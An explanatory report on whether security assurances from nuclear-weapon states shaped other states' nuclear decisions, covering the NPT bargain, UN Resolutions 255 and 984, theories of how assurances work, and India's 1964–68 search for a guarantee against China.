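# Whether security assurances shaped states' nuclear weapons decisions

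## What security assurances are and who has received them

A security assurance is a promise by one or more states not to harm another state's security, or not to let others harm it, that stops short of an ally's commitment to fight at its side. Governments have used such promises mostly to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons. States with nuclear weapons have promised states without them not to attack them with those weapons, or to help if another state does, hoping the recipients will then see less need for their own. Nearly every country now holds at least one such promise. Whether the promises changed any government's decisions is much harder to establish, and for a long time hardly anyone tried. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, knew of only one earlier empirical study of how well the promises work.

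### Promises not to attack and promises to help

Knopf defines a security assurance broadly, as any attempt by one state or group of states to convince another that the senders "either will not cause or will not allow" harm to its security. A negative assurance is a promise not to attack or threaten the recipient, and a positive assurance is a promise to help the recipient if a third party attacks or threatens it.

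In April 1982, China undertook unconditionally not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries, according to *Developments with Regard to Effective International Arrangements to Assure Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (UN Secretariat, 1995), a background paper for a diplomatic conference. A negative assurance, as diplomats usually use the term, covers only nuclear weapons. Against a conventional invasion, the recipient has just the UN Charter's general ban on force. *Negative Security Assurances After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Giovannini, 2022) lists the Charter among the sources of assurance that states have today, but points out that five nuclear-armed states can each veto the Security Council's response to a breach.

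The standard example of a positive assurance dates from June 1968. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom each declared that it would seek immediate Security Council action to help any member of the new non-proliferation treaty that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons.

An alliance guarantee asks more of the state that gives it.

| | What the promiser must do | Usual legal form | Visible backing |
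|---|---|---|---|
| Negative assurance | Refrain from attacking or threatening the recipient | National declaration; in some regions a treaty protocol | None |
| Positive assurance | Take the case to the Security Council and support help for the victim | National declaration, sometimes with a Council resolution | None |
| Alliance guarantee | Defend the ally, by force if need be | Defence treaty | Often troops on the ally's soil and a "nuclear umbrella", the threat to use nuclear weapons on the ally's behalf |

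Knopf explains that American soldiers in West Germany and South Korea served as a trip-wire because an attacking army would have had to fight them, which would have put the United States under great pressure to respond. Allies still had doubts. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, asked whether the United States would trade Chicago for Paris. A state that has only a declaration lacks a trip-wire, and it can learn little in peacetime about whether the sender means to keep its word.

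Knopf classes alliance commitments as positive assurances, but it is better to treat them separately when asking whether assurances work. The statistical studies he reviewed measured defence pacts with nuclear-armed states and left out negative assurances and all weaker positive ones. A finding that allies of the United States seldom build bombs would therefore be weak evidence about states that have a declaration but no ally.

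### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most security assurances exist because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Article IX of the treaty, in the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The states that meet this definition are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states.

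Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. They keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and to a share in its technology. Nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others make them, and all members agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty does not oblige nuclear-weapon states to refrain from using their weapons against non-nuclear-weapon members, or to help a member that is attacked.

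The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deliberately left out security assurances. *Security Assurances to Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 1993), an account by an American and a Soviet negotiator of the treaty, describes them as one of the main things the non-nuclear states wanted in return for signing. Eight non-aligned countries at the disarmament conference in Geneva asked for them from early in the talks. In November 1966 the UN General Assembly voted 97 to 2 to have the negotiators consider an assurance "urgently".

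The superpowers could not agree on the wording. In 1966 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, proposed a clause against using nuclear weapons on treaty members "which have no nuclear weapons in their territory". The United States refused, because it kept nuclear weapons in West Germany and the clause would have left the Soviet Union free to threaten that country unless they were removed. A promise to all non-nuclear members was also difficult for the United States, because NATO's strategy allowed for nuclear first use against an overwhelming conventional attack by the Warsaw Pact, and such a promise would have covered most of the Pact. The American delegation tried a version with an exception for attacks assisted by a nuclear-armed state, but it was not close enough to Kosygin's formula to satisfy the Soviet side. The two superpowers and the United Kingdom eventually took the matter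 out of the treaty and dealt with it at the United Nations.

West Germany, Italy and Japan had advanced nuclear technology and, unlike the non-aligned states, an alliance with the United States. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, that alliance was essential to their acceptance of the treaty. West Germany and Italy pressed for a treaty of limited duration because they had no guarantee that NATO would last as long as their renunciation of nuclear weapons. The demand for assurances came mainly from countries without such an alliance, notably India after its 1962 war with China.

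### What the nuclear-weapon states have promised

Since then the nuclear-weapon states have given their promises in several forms.

- From 1967: protocols to nuclear-weapon-free zones. In such a zone the states of a region ban nuclear weapons by treaty, and the nuclear-weapon states can sign a protocol in which they promise not to use or threaten to use theirs against the members. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists zones for Latin America and the Caribbean (1967), the South Pacific (1985), Southeast Asia (1995), Africa (1996) and Central Asia (2006).
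- June 1968: the UN Security Council's *Resolution 255 (1968)*. The Council welcomed the intention of "certain States" to assist treaty members that suffer nuclear aggression or the threat of it. Ten members voted for it, none against, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained.
- 1978: national declarations of non-use, which the nuclear-weapon states made around a special session of the General Assembly on disarmament.
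- 1994: promises tailored to single states. The United States undertook to give North Korea formal assurances against nuclear attack, and in December Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States gave assurances to Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, in Ukraine's case through the Budapest Memorandum.
- April 1995: new national declarations by all five, and with them Resolution 984, which is the UN Security Council's *Security assurances* (1995).

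Resolution 255 was a weak assurance. The Security Council recognised that it "would have to act immediately" after nuclear aggression, but only in accordance with the Charter, under which any permanent member can veto action. Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the Council was unlikely ever to act against any nuclear-weapon state except China, and then only while Taiwan held the Chinese seat. Many non-aligned governments said at once that they would have preferred a negative assurance.

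The negative assurances given in 1978 differed from state to state, and any exceptions reflected the military planning of the state that made them. China declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons in any circumstances. The Soviet Union kept to Kosygin's formula and covered only states with no nuclear weapons on their soil. The United Kingdom and the United States covered NPT members and states with comparable commitments, unless such a state attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear-weapon state. France offered only to negotiate assurances with states that formed nuclear-free zones, and widened the offer in 1982.

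By 1995 Russia, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had brought their texts close together, as the Acronym Institute noted, while China's promise remained unconditional. The timing was deliberate, as a conference was about to decide how long the NPT should continue. Bunn and Timerbaev had predicted that non-nuclear states would use their votes as leverage for better assurances. Resolution 984 also added some detail to the positive assurances in the 1968 resolution. The Council expected the nuclear-weapon states to bring a case to it themselves, and it invited all UN members to send medical, technical or humanitarian help. It said only that it intended to recommend suitable procedures for compensation from the aggressor if a victim asked for them. A month later the conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

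The conditions attached to these promises have continued to change. NTI's *Negative Security Assurances (NSAs)*, an overview by a non-profit security organisation, traces the current American wording to 2010, when the United States limited its promise to NPT members "in compliance with their nuclear non-proliferation obligations". The 2018 version also allows the United States to adjust the promise if developments in non-nuclear strategic weapons warrant it.

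The protocols to the nuclear-weapon-free zones are the exception to this informality. The United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties* describes them as legally binding, and Spector and Ohlde's *Negative Security Assurances* therefore treats them as an alternative to the general treaty that non-nuclear states have long requested. The zones and Mongolia, which has its own nuclear-weapon-free status, together cover more than one hundred states, according to Open Nuclear Network's *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (2026). But a protocol binds only the states that ratify it. As of 2022, according to Giovannini, all five nuclear-weapon states had ratified the Latin American protocol, but none had ratified the Southeast Asian one. States also often attach reservations when they ratify. The United Kingdom, for example, kept a right to withdraw from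 its promise to Central Asia if the spread of chemical or biological weapons made that necessary.

A single binding treaty giving security assurances to all non-nuclear-weapon states has been on the agenda in Geneva since 1979, and negotiators are no closer to agreeing on one. China and Pakistan favour it, while the United States, France and the United Kingdom prefer declarations that they can revise, according to the Lowy Institute's *The nuclear pledge that costs nothing*, a commentary of September 2026. It adds that delegates debated the matter again in June 2026 without progress. The NPT review conference had ended a month earlier with no agreed document. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists stronger language on binding negative assurances among the passages that drafters had already cut or weakened. NTI attributes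 the reluctance to nuclear-weapon states' fear that a universal ban on use would limit their options in an unforeseen crisis and weaken the nuclear protection they extend to their allies.

### Who promises whom

Knopf sorts assurances into four formats by the number of senders and recipients. A bilateral assurance goes from one state to one other, as when the United States made a promise to North Korea in 1994. A generalized individual assurance goes from one state to all others, as in each nuclear-weapon state's declarations. A focused multilateral assurance goes from several states to one, and Knopf's example is the promise to Ukraine after the Soviet Union broke up. A global assurance goes from all states to all. There is no full example of a global assurance, but Knopf imagines a UN resolution that would require every state, nuclear or not, to give economic and medical help to the victim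 of a nuclear attack. Resolution 984 comes fairly close, except that the Security Council only invited states to help. The zone protocols fall somewhere between the formats, since each nuclear-weapon state ratifies for itself and the recipients are a region.

The format of an assurance affects how much one can learn from a case. More than 165 non-nuclear members of the NPT received the 1995 declarations at the same time. If one of them later wanted a bomb and its neighbour did not, the declarations alone cannot explain the difference, because both states had received them. A promise to a single state is easier to compare with that state's behaviour, but it usually comes as part of a larger deal, and the deal's other terms may explain the behaviour instead.

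### The decisions a promise might change

"Going nuclear" covers several decisions, which governments make years apart and for different reasons. A government explores a nuclear weapon when it funds studies or research with a bomb in mind but has not decided to build one. It pursues a weapon once its leaders have decided to build one and put people and facilities to work on it. It acquires one when it has a device that would work. Rollback means cutting or ending an existing programme or arsenal.

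Joining the NPT is another separate decision, and a poor proxy for the others. The treaty has 191 parties, counting North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal remains legally contested, and most of them never had a weapons programme to stop. A state can also pursue weapons while a member, as Iraq did secretly in the 1980s. Under Article X, a member can leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A promise could therefore help persuade a state to join the treaty, or to stay in it, without affecting any weapons programme.

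The general promises are better suited to encouraging states to join the treaty than to persuading members to give up secret weapons programmes. Only treaty members are eligible for the help promised in Resolutions 255 and 984, so a state outside the treaty gains something by joining. A member that secretly pursues a weapon breaks its obligations and, since 2010, has not been covered by the American promise of non-use. If its government wants an American assurance before giving up the programme, it has to negotiate a separate one.

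## How a promise could change a nuclear decision, and what would prove it

A promise could change a government's mind about nuclear weapons in at least four ways. It could make the government feel less threatened, give it protection that makes a bomb unnecessary, help domestic opponents of the bomb win the argument, or reduce the prestige of nuclear weapons. These depend on different conditions, so a promise that does nothing for a badly frightened state might still help in one that is divided over whether to build a bomb.

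Knopf offered fourteen hypotheses about when assurances work, drawn from research on deterrence and on why states seek nuclear weapons. He drafted them for an August 2009 workshop at which specialists examined individual countries. They are starting points for research, and Knopf calls his suggestions speculative.

The most basic of them is that assurances work better when fear of attack is a significant reason a state wants the bomb. Fear may explain fewer cases than people assume. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) compared three explanations: that states build the bomb to counter foreign threats, that scientists, officers and politicians push for it in their own interest, and that leaders want it as a symbol of a modern or powerful state. Sagan concluded that each explains some past cases well and others badly.

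### Making a government feel less threatened

A state that fears a nuclear-armed country may want a bomb to deter it. If that country promises not to attack, and the state believes it, the bomb becomes less useful. Knopf expects such promises to matter most to states that see one of the five nuclear-weapon states as a direct threat, and to states without a dangerous neighbour, particularly non-aligned ones that hope to keep their region free of nuclear weapons. An American promise not to attack does little to reduce the danger from a neighbour.

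Knopf expects a state's belief in a promise to depend on the promise's form and the sender's record. Public promises should count for more than private ones, because a government that breaks them embarrasses itself abroad and at home. Legally binding promises should count for more than mere declarations. A reputation for keeping other commitments should also help, so a nuclear-weapon state that neglects its NPT duty to pursue disarmament may weaken its own promise of non-use. National missile defences should make the sender's promise less credible, since a country that expects to intercept most of the retaliation has less reason to avoid striking first. Knopf also draws on psychology to argue that people who already see another country as an enemy tend to discount evidence to the contrary, so the sender may have to repeat the promise or support it with an action that nobody can ignore.

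Scholars who explain proliferation by foreign threats have little faith that promises of non-use will work in the long term. According to Sagan, they reason that such promises may help for a while, but that rivals in a world without a higher authority remain suspicious of one another.

### When a signal of restraint is believable

An aggressor has good reason to promise that it will not attack, so a promise alone does not help the recipient tell an aggressor from a peaceful state. Using game theory, the political scientist Andrew Kydd found in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. To reassure the recipient, a state must give up more than an aggressor would, but not so much that it is left open to attack if the recipient turns out to be the aggressor.

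*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) uses a version of Kydd's game with numerical payoffs. Two states each choose whether to cooperate, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. If neither cooperates, both get 0. A state that cooperates alone gets −1. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if only the other does, while for a hostile state those two payoffs are reversed. The states play two rounds, and the stakes in the first can be larger or smaller than in the second.

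When the opening stakes are very low, a hostile state will cooperate at first so that it can exploit its partner when more is at stake. When they are very high, even a benign state will not take the risk. Between these extremes, only benign states cooperate, so cooperating shows that a state is benign. Suppose each state puts the chance that the other is benign at one in three. With the payoffs above, the opening round then has to be worth between 0.67 and 2 times as much as the final round. Some workable range exists however low trust is, as long as it is above zero, and Kydd concluded that genuine security seekers can always find signals to reassure each other. But the range is very narrow when trust is low. If trust falls to one in ten, the opening round has to be worth between 0.2 and 0.25 times as much as the final one, and a government would need to judge the stakes very precisely.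 Kydd's critics call this a "Goldilocks problem" and doubt that suitable conditions often arise.

Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money and produced 8,046 observations. The results went in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign pairs cooperated most in the final round when the opening stakes were intermediate, and benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes but nearly 85% at the highest. However, cooperation was much rarer than the theory implies. When players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a benign partner, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for small sums are a poor guide to how often governments would fail to cooperate, but Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation,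 so the shortfall is a reason to doubt that a good signal can make up for deep mistrust.

A bare declaration of non-use does not meet Kydd's condition, because an aggressor could make one while giving up almost nothing. Cutting an arsenal or abandoning a war plan is a greater sacrifice and therefore more informative. The superpowers' dispute over wording in the 1960s shows how hard it can be to meet both halves of the condition at once. A promise that covered the Warsaw Pact's non-nuclear members would have conflicted with NATO's plans for first use. That conflict would have made the promise informative, but it was also why the United States refused to give it.

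### Taking the place of the bomb

A positive assurance is supposed to make a government confident enough of outside help that it does without a bomb, even if it still expects trouble. Knopf expects such assurances to appeal most to states with threatening neighbours. He thinks they will be more effective when the two countries have close political and economic ties, because the sender then has its own reasons to come to the recipient's aid. Troops on the recipient's soil and missile defences that protect it directly should also help. A missile defence of the sender's own territory weakens a promise not to attack, but it might strengthen a promise to help, since the United States would be readier to defend Seoul if it did not expect to lose Los Angeles.

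Nearly everything on that list comes with an alliance, and a Security Council resolution provides none of it. Knopf raises the possibility of an intermediate option, in which the sender offers a conventional military response, missile defences and non-military aid, but no nuclear umbrella.

### Helping the bomb's opponents at home

Officials in the same government often disagree about nuclear weapons. After China's nuclear test in 1964, according to Sagan, the Indian prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, argued against an arsenal, partly because of its estimated cost of $42–84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for the bomb and claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and separation plants.

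Knopf thinks a well-timed promise could change the outcome of such a dispute. Even officials who want the bomb to advance their own careers or budgets usually argue for it as a matter of national security. If the country they describe as the enemy publicly promises not to attack, their opponents can use that promise to counter the argument. Promises to help the state's rivals could work indirectly. If the United States responds to a nuclear programme by visibly strengthening its commitments to the neighbours, opponents can argue that the programme has made their own country less safe. Knopf suggests this approach for North Korea, but warns that it could backfire if hard-liners there have complete control.

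He therefore expects assurances to work better where civilians control the armed forces and the nuclear laboratories, and while a real debate is still going on. He also expects promises written for one country to work better than general ones, because the sender can address the particular fears of that country's leaders. He recommends combining promises with positive incentives such as trade and investment, which strengthen politicians who want to open the economy. Sanctions also give these politicians a reason to abandon the bomb, but tend to help their nationalist opponents.

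### Lowering the standing of nuclear weapons

In 1959 Charles de Gaulle told President Eisenhower that a France without world responsibility would be unworthy of herself, and gave this as a reason for acquiring atomic weapons. Sagan thinks prestige explains the French bomb better than the Soviet threat does, since West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several other European countries faced a similar threat and could have built a bomb but did not. He thinks the NPT had changed what brought prestige by the 1990s, so that a government could gain more respect by belonging to the treaty than by testing a weapon.

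Promises of non-use might contribute to such a change because they imply that nuclear weapons have only a narrow purpose, so Knopf expects negative assurances to do more than positive ones where norms matter. A nuclear umbrella implies that the weapons are still valuable, and a state that reassures an ally by being ready to use them can make its own promise of non-use look insincere. If promises of non-use do contribute to the change, their effect would be very hard to detect, because it would build up over decades and, like the 1995 declarations, reach nearly every country at once.

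### A simple model of the decision

The following model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A state forgoes the bomb when

r × p × (1 − q × d) × L < C

where

- p is the chance of a severe attack
- L is the loss the state would suffer in such an attack
- r is the share of that risk that a bomb would remove
- C is the cost of the programme, including any aid or trade the state would forfeit by building a bomb
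- q is the state's credence that the sender will keep the promise
- d is the share of the threat that the promise removes if the sender keeps it.

The left-hand side is the expected loss that a bomb would prevent. Without a promise, it is r × p × L. If r = 0.6, L = 100, C = 5 and q = d = 0.5, the promise cuts the value of the bomb by a quarter.

| Chance of severe attack | Value of the bomb without the promise | Value with the promise | Decision (cost = 5) |
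|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2.25 | Forgoes the bomb either way |
| 10% | 6 | 4.5 | Forgoes it only with the promise |
| 20% | 12 | 9 | Builds it either way |

With these numbers, the promise changes the decision only if the chance of attack is between about 8% and 11%. Safer states do not need the promise, and it is not enough for more threatened ones.

The table's bottom row probably overstates the promise's effect, because the table gives all three states the same credence in it. Knopf (2009) notes in his workshop report, *Security Assurances and Nonproliferation*, that the states most worried about their security were the readiest to ask for assurances and the slowest to believe them. If q falls to 0.2 for the state with a 20% chance of attack, the promise lowers the value of the bomb only from 12 to 10.8. Even complete confidence would lower it only to 6, which still exceeds the cost.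 A promise that would remove 90% of the threat if kept would be enough, but only if the state thought it at least about 65% likely to be kept. Few declarations could meet that standard, though an alliance with troops in place might.

The value of d depends on where the threat comes from. For a state that fears only its neighbour, a distant power's promise not to attack has a d close to zero, however sincere the promise is.

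The model represents the government as a single, cautious, calculating decision-maker, so it fits best where fear is the main motive. It includes other motives only roughly, through the cost of a programme, C. A strong norm against nuclear weapons raises that cost, and a powerful domestic lobby that profits from the programme lowers the cost the government perceives.

### Why cause is hard to establish

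Suppose that nuclear-armed states give promises to ten countries with a 5% chance of being attacked, and none to ten countries with a 20% chance. On the numbers above, every country with a promise forgoes the bomb and every country without one builds it. The correlation is perfect, but the promises make no difference, because the safer countries would have forgone the bomb anyway and the threatened ones would have built it even with a promise. This is a selection effect, and it can also make useful promises look useless if nuclear-armed states give them mainly to the countries most likely to build the bomb.

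Knopf cites the political scientist Etel Solingen, who pointed out that Britain and France pursued nuclear weapons although they had a nuclear-armed ally, while Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Libya turned away from them without one. Her examples are good evidence that protection is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. They do not show that protection has no effect, since the protected states may have faced more danger to begin with.

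Renouncing nuclear weapons can also lead to a stronger alliance, rather than the other way round. Maria Rost Rublee, another scholar Knopf cites, suggests that some states decided to renounce nuclear weapons and only afterwards strengthened their alliance with a nuclear-armed state. Researchers who compared cases without checking the dates would wrongly attribute the earlier decision to the stronger alliance.

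Some governments may have pretended to want a bomb. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, credits the United States above all with creating a political climate that encouraged states to give up or restrain their nuclear programmes. But according to Knopf, Levite also saw a moral hazard in rewarding them, with Italy as his example, because a state that wanted closer ties with an ally might hint at a programme it had no intention of pursuing. When such a state later "gives up" the bomb, the ally's promise appears to have worked, even though the state never meant to build one.

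Italy's archives support Levite only in part. Nuti (2011), in *Italy's Nuclear Choices*, studied a short-lived late-1950s plan for France, Italy and West Germany to produce nuclear weapons together. He concludes that for Italy the plan was one more way to press the United States to share control of American weapons. But the diary of Amintore Fanfani, then foreign minister, records a later interest in an Italian bomb. At a meeting of Italy's Supreme Defence Council in February 1967, Fanfani thought that the president, Giuseppe Saragat, was ready to sponsor one. More moderate ministers objected, and the government dropped the idea. Italy's interest in nuclear weapons was therefore partly a bargaining tactic and partly real. Its main purpose was equal rank with the other European powers, which a promise of protection could not have provided.

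Promises also tend to come with money, diplomatic recognition or pressure. Suppose the state in the model with a 20% chance of attack is also offered an aid package that it would lose by building a bomb. If the package raises C from 5 to 10, the state forgoes the bomb only if it gets both the promise and the aid. If a larger package raises C to 13, the aid is enough and the promise is unnecessary. In both cases, an outside observer would see a deal that included a promise, followed by restraint. Knopf reports that in several of the workshop's cases it mattered a good deal whether the sender had combined assurances with recognition or incentives, and he calls judging their impact "quite tricky". Statistical studies have the same problem across many countries at once.

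### Tests for the individual cases

Four tests help to separate these explanations, and the country histories that follow rely on them.

The simplest test is timing. If a promise caused a decision, the government must have received or expected the promise before deciding. Sagan uses dates this way to dispute the common view that the 1956 Suez crisis drove France to build the bomb. A French prime minister had started secret weapons research in December 1954, and the defence ministry had approved money for a prototype in May 1955. Timing is better for ruling out causes than for confirming them. Sagan complains that scholars too often start from a nuclear decision and work backwards to a change in the outside world that "must" have caused it, and they could easily do the same with promises.

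Internal documents can show whether officials discussed the promise when they decided, and what they thought it was worth. They deserve more weight than speeches or memoirs, because leaders have an interest in presenting their choices as good for national security. Many people believed that the United States had given Sweden a secret guarantee. The historian Thomas Jonter searched the archives and told the workshop he had found no evidence of an official one, though American officers may have dropped informal hints that Swedish leaders took seriously. Sometimes nobody wrote down the leader's reasons. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved the 1974 nuclear test without asking questions at the decisive meetings or explaining her decision.

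A third kind of evidence is whether the state bargained over the wording. A government that expects to rely on a promise has reason to care about who gives it, what would trigger it, which exceptions it contains and how long it lasts. If negotiators accept a vague text but argue for months about compensation, the compensation probably mattered more to them. Hard bargaining over the text is weaker evidence than indifference to it, because a government may also dispute the wording to gain time or win more concessions. Italy, for example, sought many revisions to the NPT, in large part, according to Nuti, because it resented a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states in Europe.

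The most informative evidence comes from refusals, because they show what a state does without the promise it wanted. If it asks for a promise, fails to get one and still forgoes the bomb, the promise was not necessary. If it starts a nuclear weapons programme soon afterwards, the promise might have prevented it, although the government may have asked only so that it could later blame the refusal. Italy wanted a share in the control of NATO's nuclear weapons, but lost most hope of getting it when the United States turned to the NPT instead. It considered building its own bomb, rejected the idea, and ratified the treaty in 1975. Shared control was therefore not a condition of Italian restraint. But Italy kept its American alliance throughout, so its case cannot show what a state without an ally would do if other governments refused it even a promise.

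## Promises of help to states without an ally

Unlike Italy, India and Sweden had no nuclear-armed ally. Both stayed out of alliances on principle, and both had the scientists and reactors to make a bomb a realistic prospect in the 1960s. India spent almost three years seeking a guarantee against China, got a weak one, and refused to sign the NPT. Sweden signed in August 1968, although the historian who has searched the archives found no formal promise to protect it.

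### India looks for a guarantee

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, two years after its war with India. On 18 October President Lyndon Johnson promised America's "strong support against some threat of nuclear blackmail" to states that did not seek nuclear weapons, if they needed it. He named no country and did not say what the support would be.

Johnson's pledge did little to calm Indian officials. Plimsoll (1964), in *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs*, told the Australian government that, according to the head of India's National Defence College, 25% of the college's staff and students wanted an Indian bomb the day after the Chinese test, and 75% did within a month. Narayanan (1964), writing from the foreign ministry's China division, argued in *India and the Chinese Bomb* that the test would alter the political balance of Asia and that an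 Indian bomb would be justified. *The nuclear guarantee episode* (2001), an article in the Indian magazine Frontline based on declassified American records, quotes a report sent on 3 December by the American ambassador, Chester Bowles. He had received a confidential tip that the cabinet had told Homi Bhabha to begin the first stages of work on a bomb. If the tip was accurate, Johnson's pledge did not stop the cabinet from ordering early weapons work within seven weeks.

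A firmer American promise was awkward for both governments. Bowles had suggested a "quiet understanding" that would give India a nuclear umbrella like Japan's. But India's ambassador in Washington said in November 1964 that a non-aligned country could not enter a firm defence agreement, so any offer of aid would have to stay informal. According to an editorial note to Foster's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American military chiefs supported general assurances to non-nuclear states but opposed a joint guarantee with the Soviet Union and any step with India that would alienate Pakistan.

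Lal Bahadur Shastri, the Indian prime minister, raised the subject of nuclear protection with his British counterpart, Harold Wilson, in December 1964. He then denied having asked for a nuclear shield. According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, he told an American envoy in March 1965 that many states lacked nuclear weapons and that India would be wrong to ask for protection only for itself. He had publicly called for a guarantee to all of them.

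India still had no offer of help beyond Johnson's words when Shastri's successor, Indira Gandhi, sent her secretary, L.K. Jha, to the nuclear capitals in April 1967. According to a text drafted for parliament, *Draft reply starred question no 341*, Jha was to discuss the security of a country with neither nuclear weapons nor an alliance. Vikram Sarabhai, who had succeeded Bhabha as head of the Atomic Energy Commission, joined the talks in Washington.

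They wanted a declaration from both superpowers at once. An Indian official who had worked on the idea with Sarabhai later told the American broadcaster WGBH that a superpower acting alone might hold back because the aggressor was its ally, or because it feared that the other superpower would join the opposite side. If both had made the same commitment, neither would have those excuses. The official thought such a declaration would slow the spread of nuclear weapons better than the NPT, since a state that built a bomb to threaten a non-nuclear neighbour would face both superpowers.

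Moscow had drafted an assurance and revised it after India objected. In *Nuclear Security*, a top-secret memo to the prime minister's office, Jha (1967) still found the revision weak. It mentioned the NPT, which the first draft had not, and said that the nuclear-armed members of the Security Council "will have to act immediately", where Jha wanted a flat statement that the Soviet Union would act. He wrote an alternative that committed the American government to "prompt, effective and adequate action" to counter a nuclear threat. The Soviet foreign ministry rejected his version without specific reasons. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, did not want a promise that would need fresh Senate approval.

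In June the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Rusk that he wanted to link any guarantee to the NPT, which Rusk suspected India would oppose. By September, according to Frontline, India's deputy prime minister was telling Rusk that he doubted the value of security assurances. That month the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Moscow had rejected a joint guarantee.

### What Resolution 255 offered instead

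The three nuclear powers that backed the NPT took their own draft resolution on security assurances to the United Nations in 1968. *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968), a top-secret note by an Indian ambassador, described the draft's faults two months before the Security Council adopted it. The table compares Husain's assessment with the requirements that Jha had given the State Department a year earlier.

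| What India asked for in 1967 | What the 1968 draft and declarations contained |
|---|---|
| Protection for non-nuclear states in general | Protection for NPT members only |
| A guarantee convincing enough to deter an attacker and reassure the public | A declaration of intent, with no obligation beyond the UN Charter |
| Prompt action in self-defence, with the Security Council considering the matter afterwards | A reminder that the right of self-defence exists, with no promise to act on it before the Council does |
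| Help whatever the merits of the dispute | Freedom for each of the three powers to decide whether "blackmail" or "aggression" had occurred |

The draft also lacked any promise of non-use. Resolution 255 kept, almost word for word, the phrase Jha had found too weak in the Soviet text, recognising that the Council "would have to act immediately". But Husain thought the three powers had some grounds for saying that they could go no further given the politics of the day, and that their restatement of the right to act before the Council did was a significant commitment.

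According to the UN Security Council's record, a delegate who supported the resolution made a similar case on 18 June. He argued that strictly non-aligned states had been reluctant to accept any tie that might look like a departure from non-alignment, so an assurance within the UN Charter was the best solution available at the time.

India abstained, although a committee of senior civil servants had recommended voting against the paragraph that welcomed the three powers' intention to help. Husain advised against expressing strong views or casting a negative vote, because India might still benefit from the resolution "in the unlikely event" of a Chinese nuclear threat or attack. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar (1968) decided that India should abstain. India evidently valued the promise enough to avoid offending the powers that made it,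 but not enough to join the treaty.

### Whether a better guarantee would have changed India's mind

A week before the Security Council's vote on security assurances, the General Assembly had endorsed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by 95 votes to 4, with India among 21 abstentions. India said it stayed out because the NPT discriminated between nuclear and non-nuclear states. IDSA's *NPT@50* (2020), a brief from an Indian defence institute, points to other influences, including domestic pressure for a bomb after China's tests. If those influences were strong enough, no guarantee would have brought India into the treaty.

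The records from April 1968 support that view. Husain assumed that India would not sign the NPT, and he advised diplomats not to overplay the Chinese threat, because other governments might take it for India's main objection and try to remove it by "providing more security assurances". He also worried that overplaying the threat would frighten the Indian public into demanding a bomb. A government that still hoped for a guarantee would have wanted the nuclear powers to think China was its main concern. Haksar told the delegation to ask for assurances for all non-nuclear states, unconnected with the NPT, but to propose no amendments to the draft. India had argued over every clause in 1967 but did not try to change the text in 1968.

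Status mattered to Indian officials even while they sought security assurances. Jha told Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, that there were two obstacles to signing the treaty: China, and the fact that the treaty seemed likely to curtail the confidence and prestige India gained from nuclear technology. The diplomat R.K. Nehru had told Plimsoll in 1964 that some Indians favoured a test because African and Asian countries did not believe India could make a bomb.

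None of this proves that the search was a sham. Frontline asks whether India was in earnest or merely wanted to show up the great powers, and bases its doubts on the claim that India never offered a text of its own, but Jha's memo shows that he did offer one. The evidence that officials had lost interest also dates from after the search had failed, and the failure may have contributed to their loss of interest. The government might have been more receptive to an earlier and firmer offer, but nobody made one. *The Making of a 'Ship-to-Mouth' Nuclear Power* (Sarkar 2014) argues that the Johnson administration gave priority to non-proliferation yet would not take the steps needed to keep India from deciding to build the bomb, partly because officials believed India would eventually go nuclear anyway. In July 1966 Rusk advised against "dramatic steps", and Johnson agreed.

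Probably no available guarantee would have satisfied India in 1967. Non-alignment ruled out a treaty with Washington alone. A joint promise needed Soviet consent, and Moscow wanted India to join the NPT in return. India also wanted a binding promise, but that would have required Senate approval, which Rusk wanted to avoid seeking.

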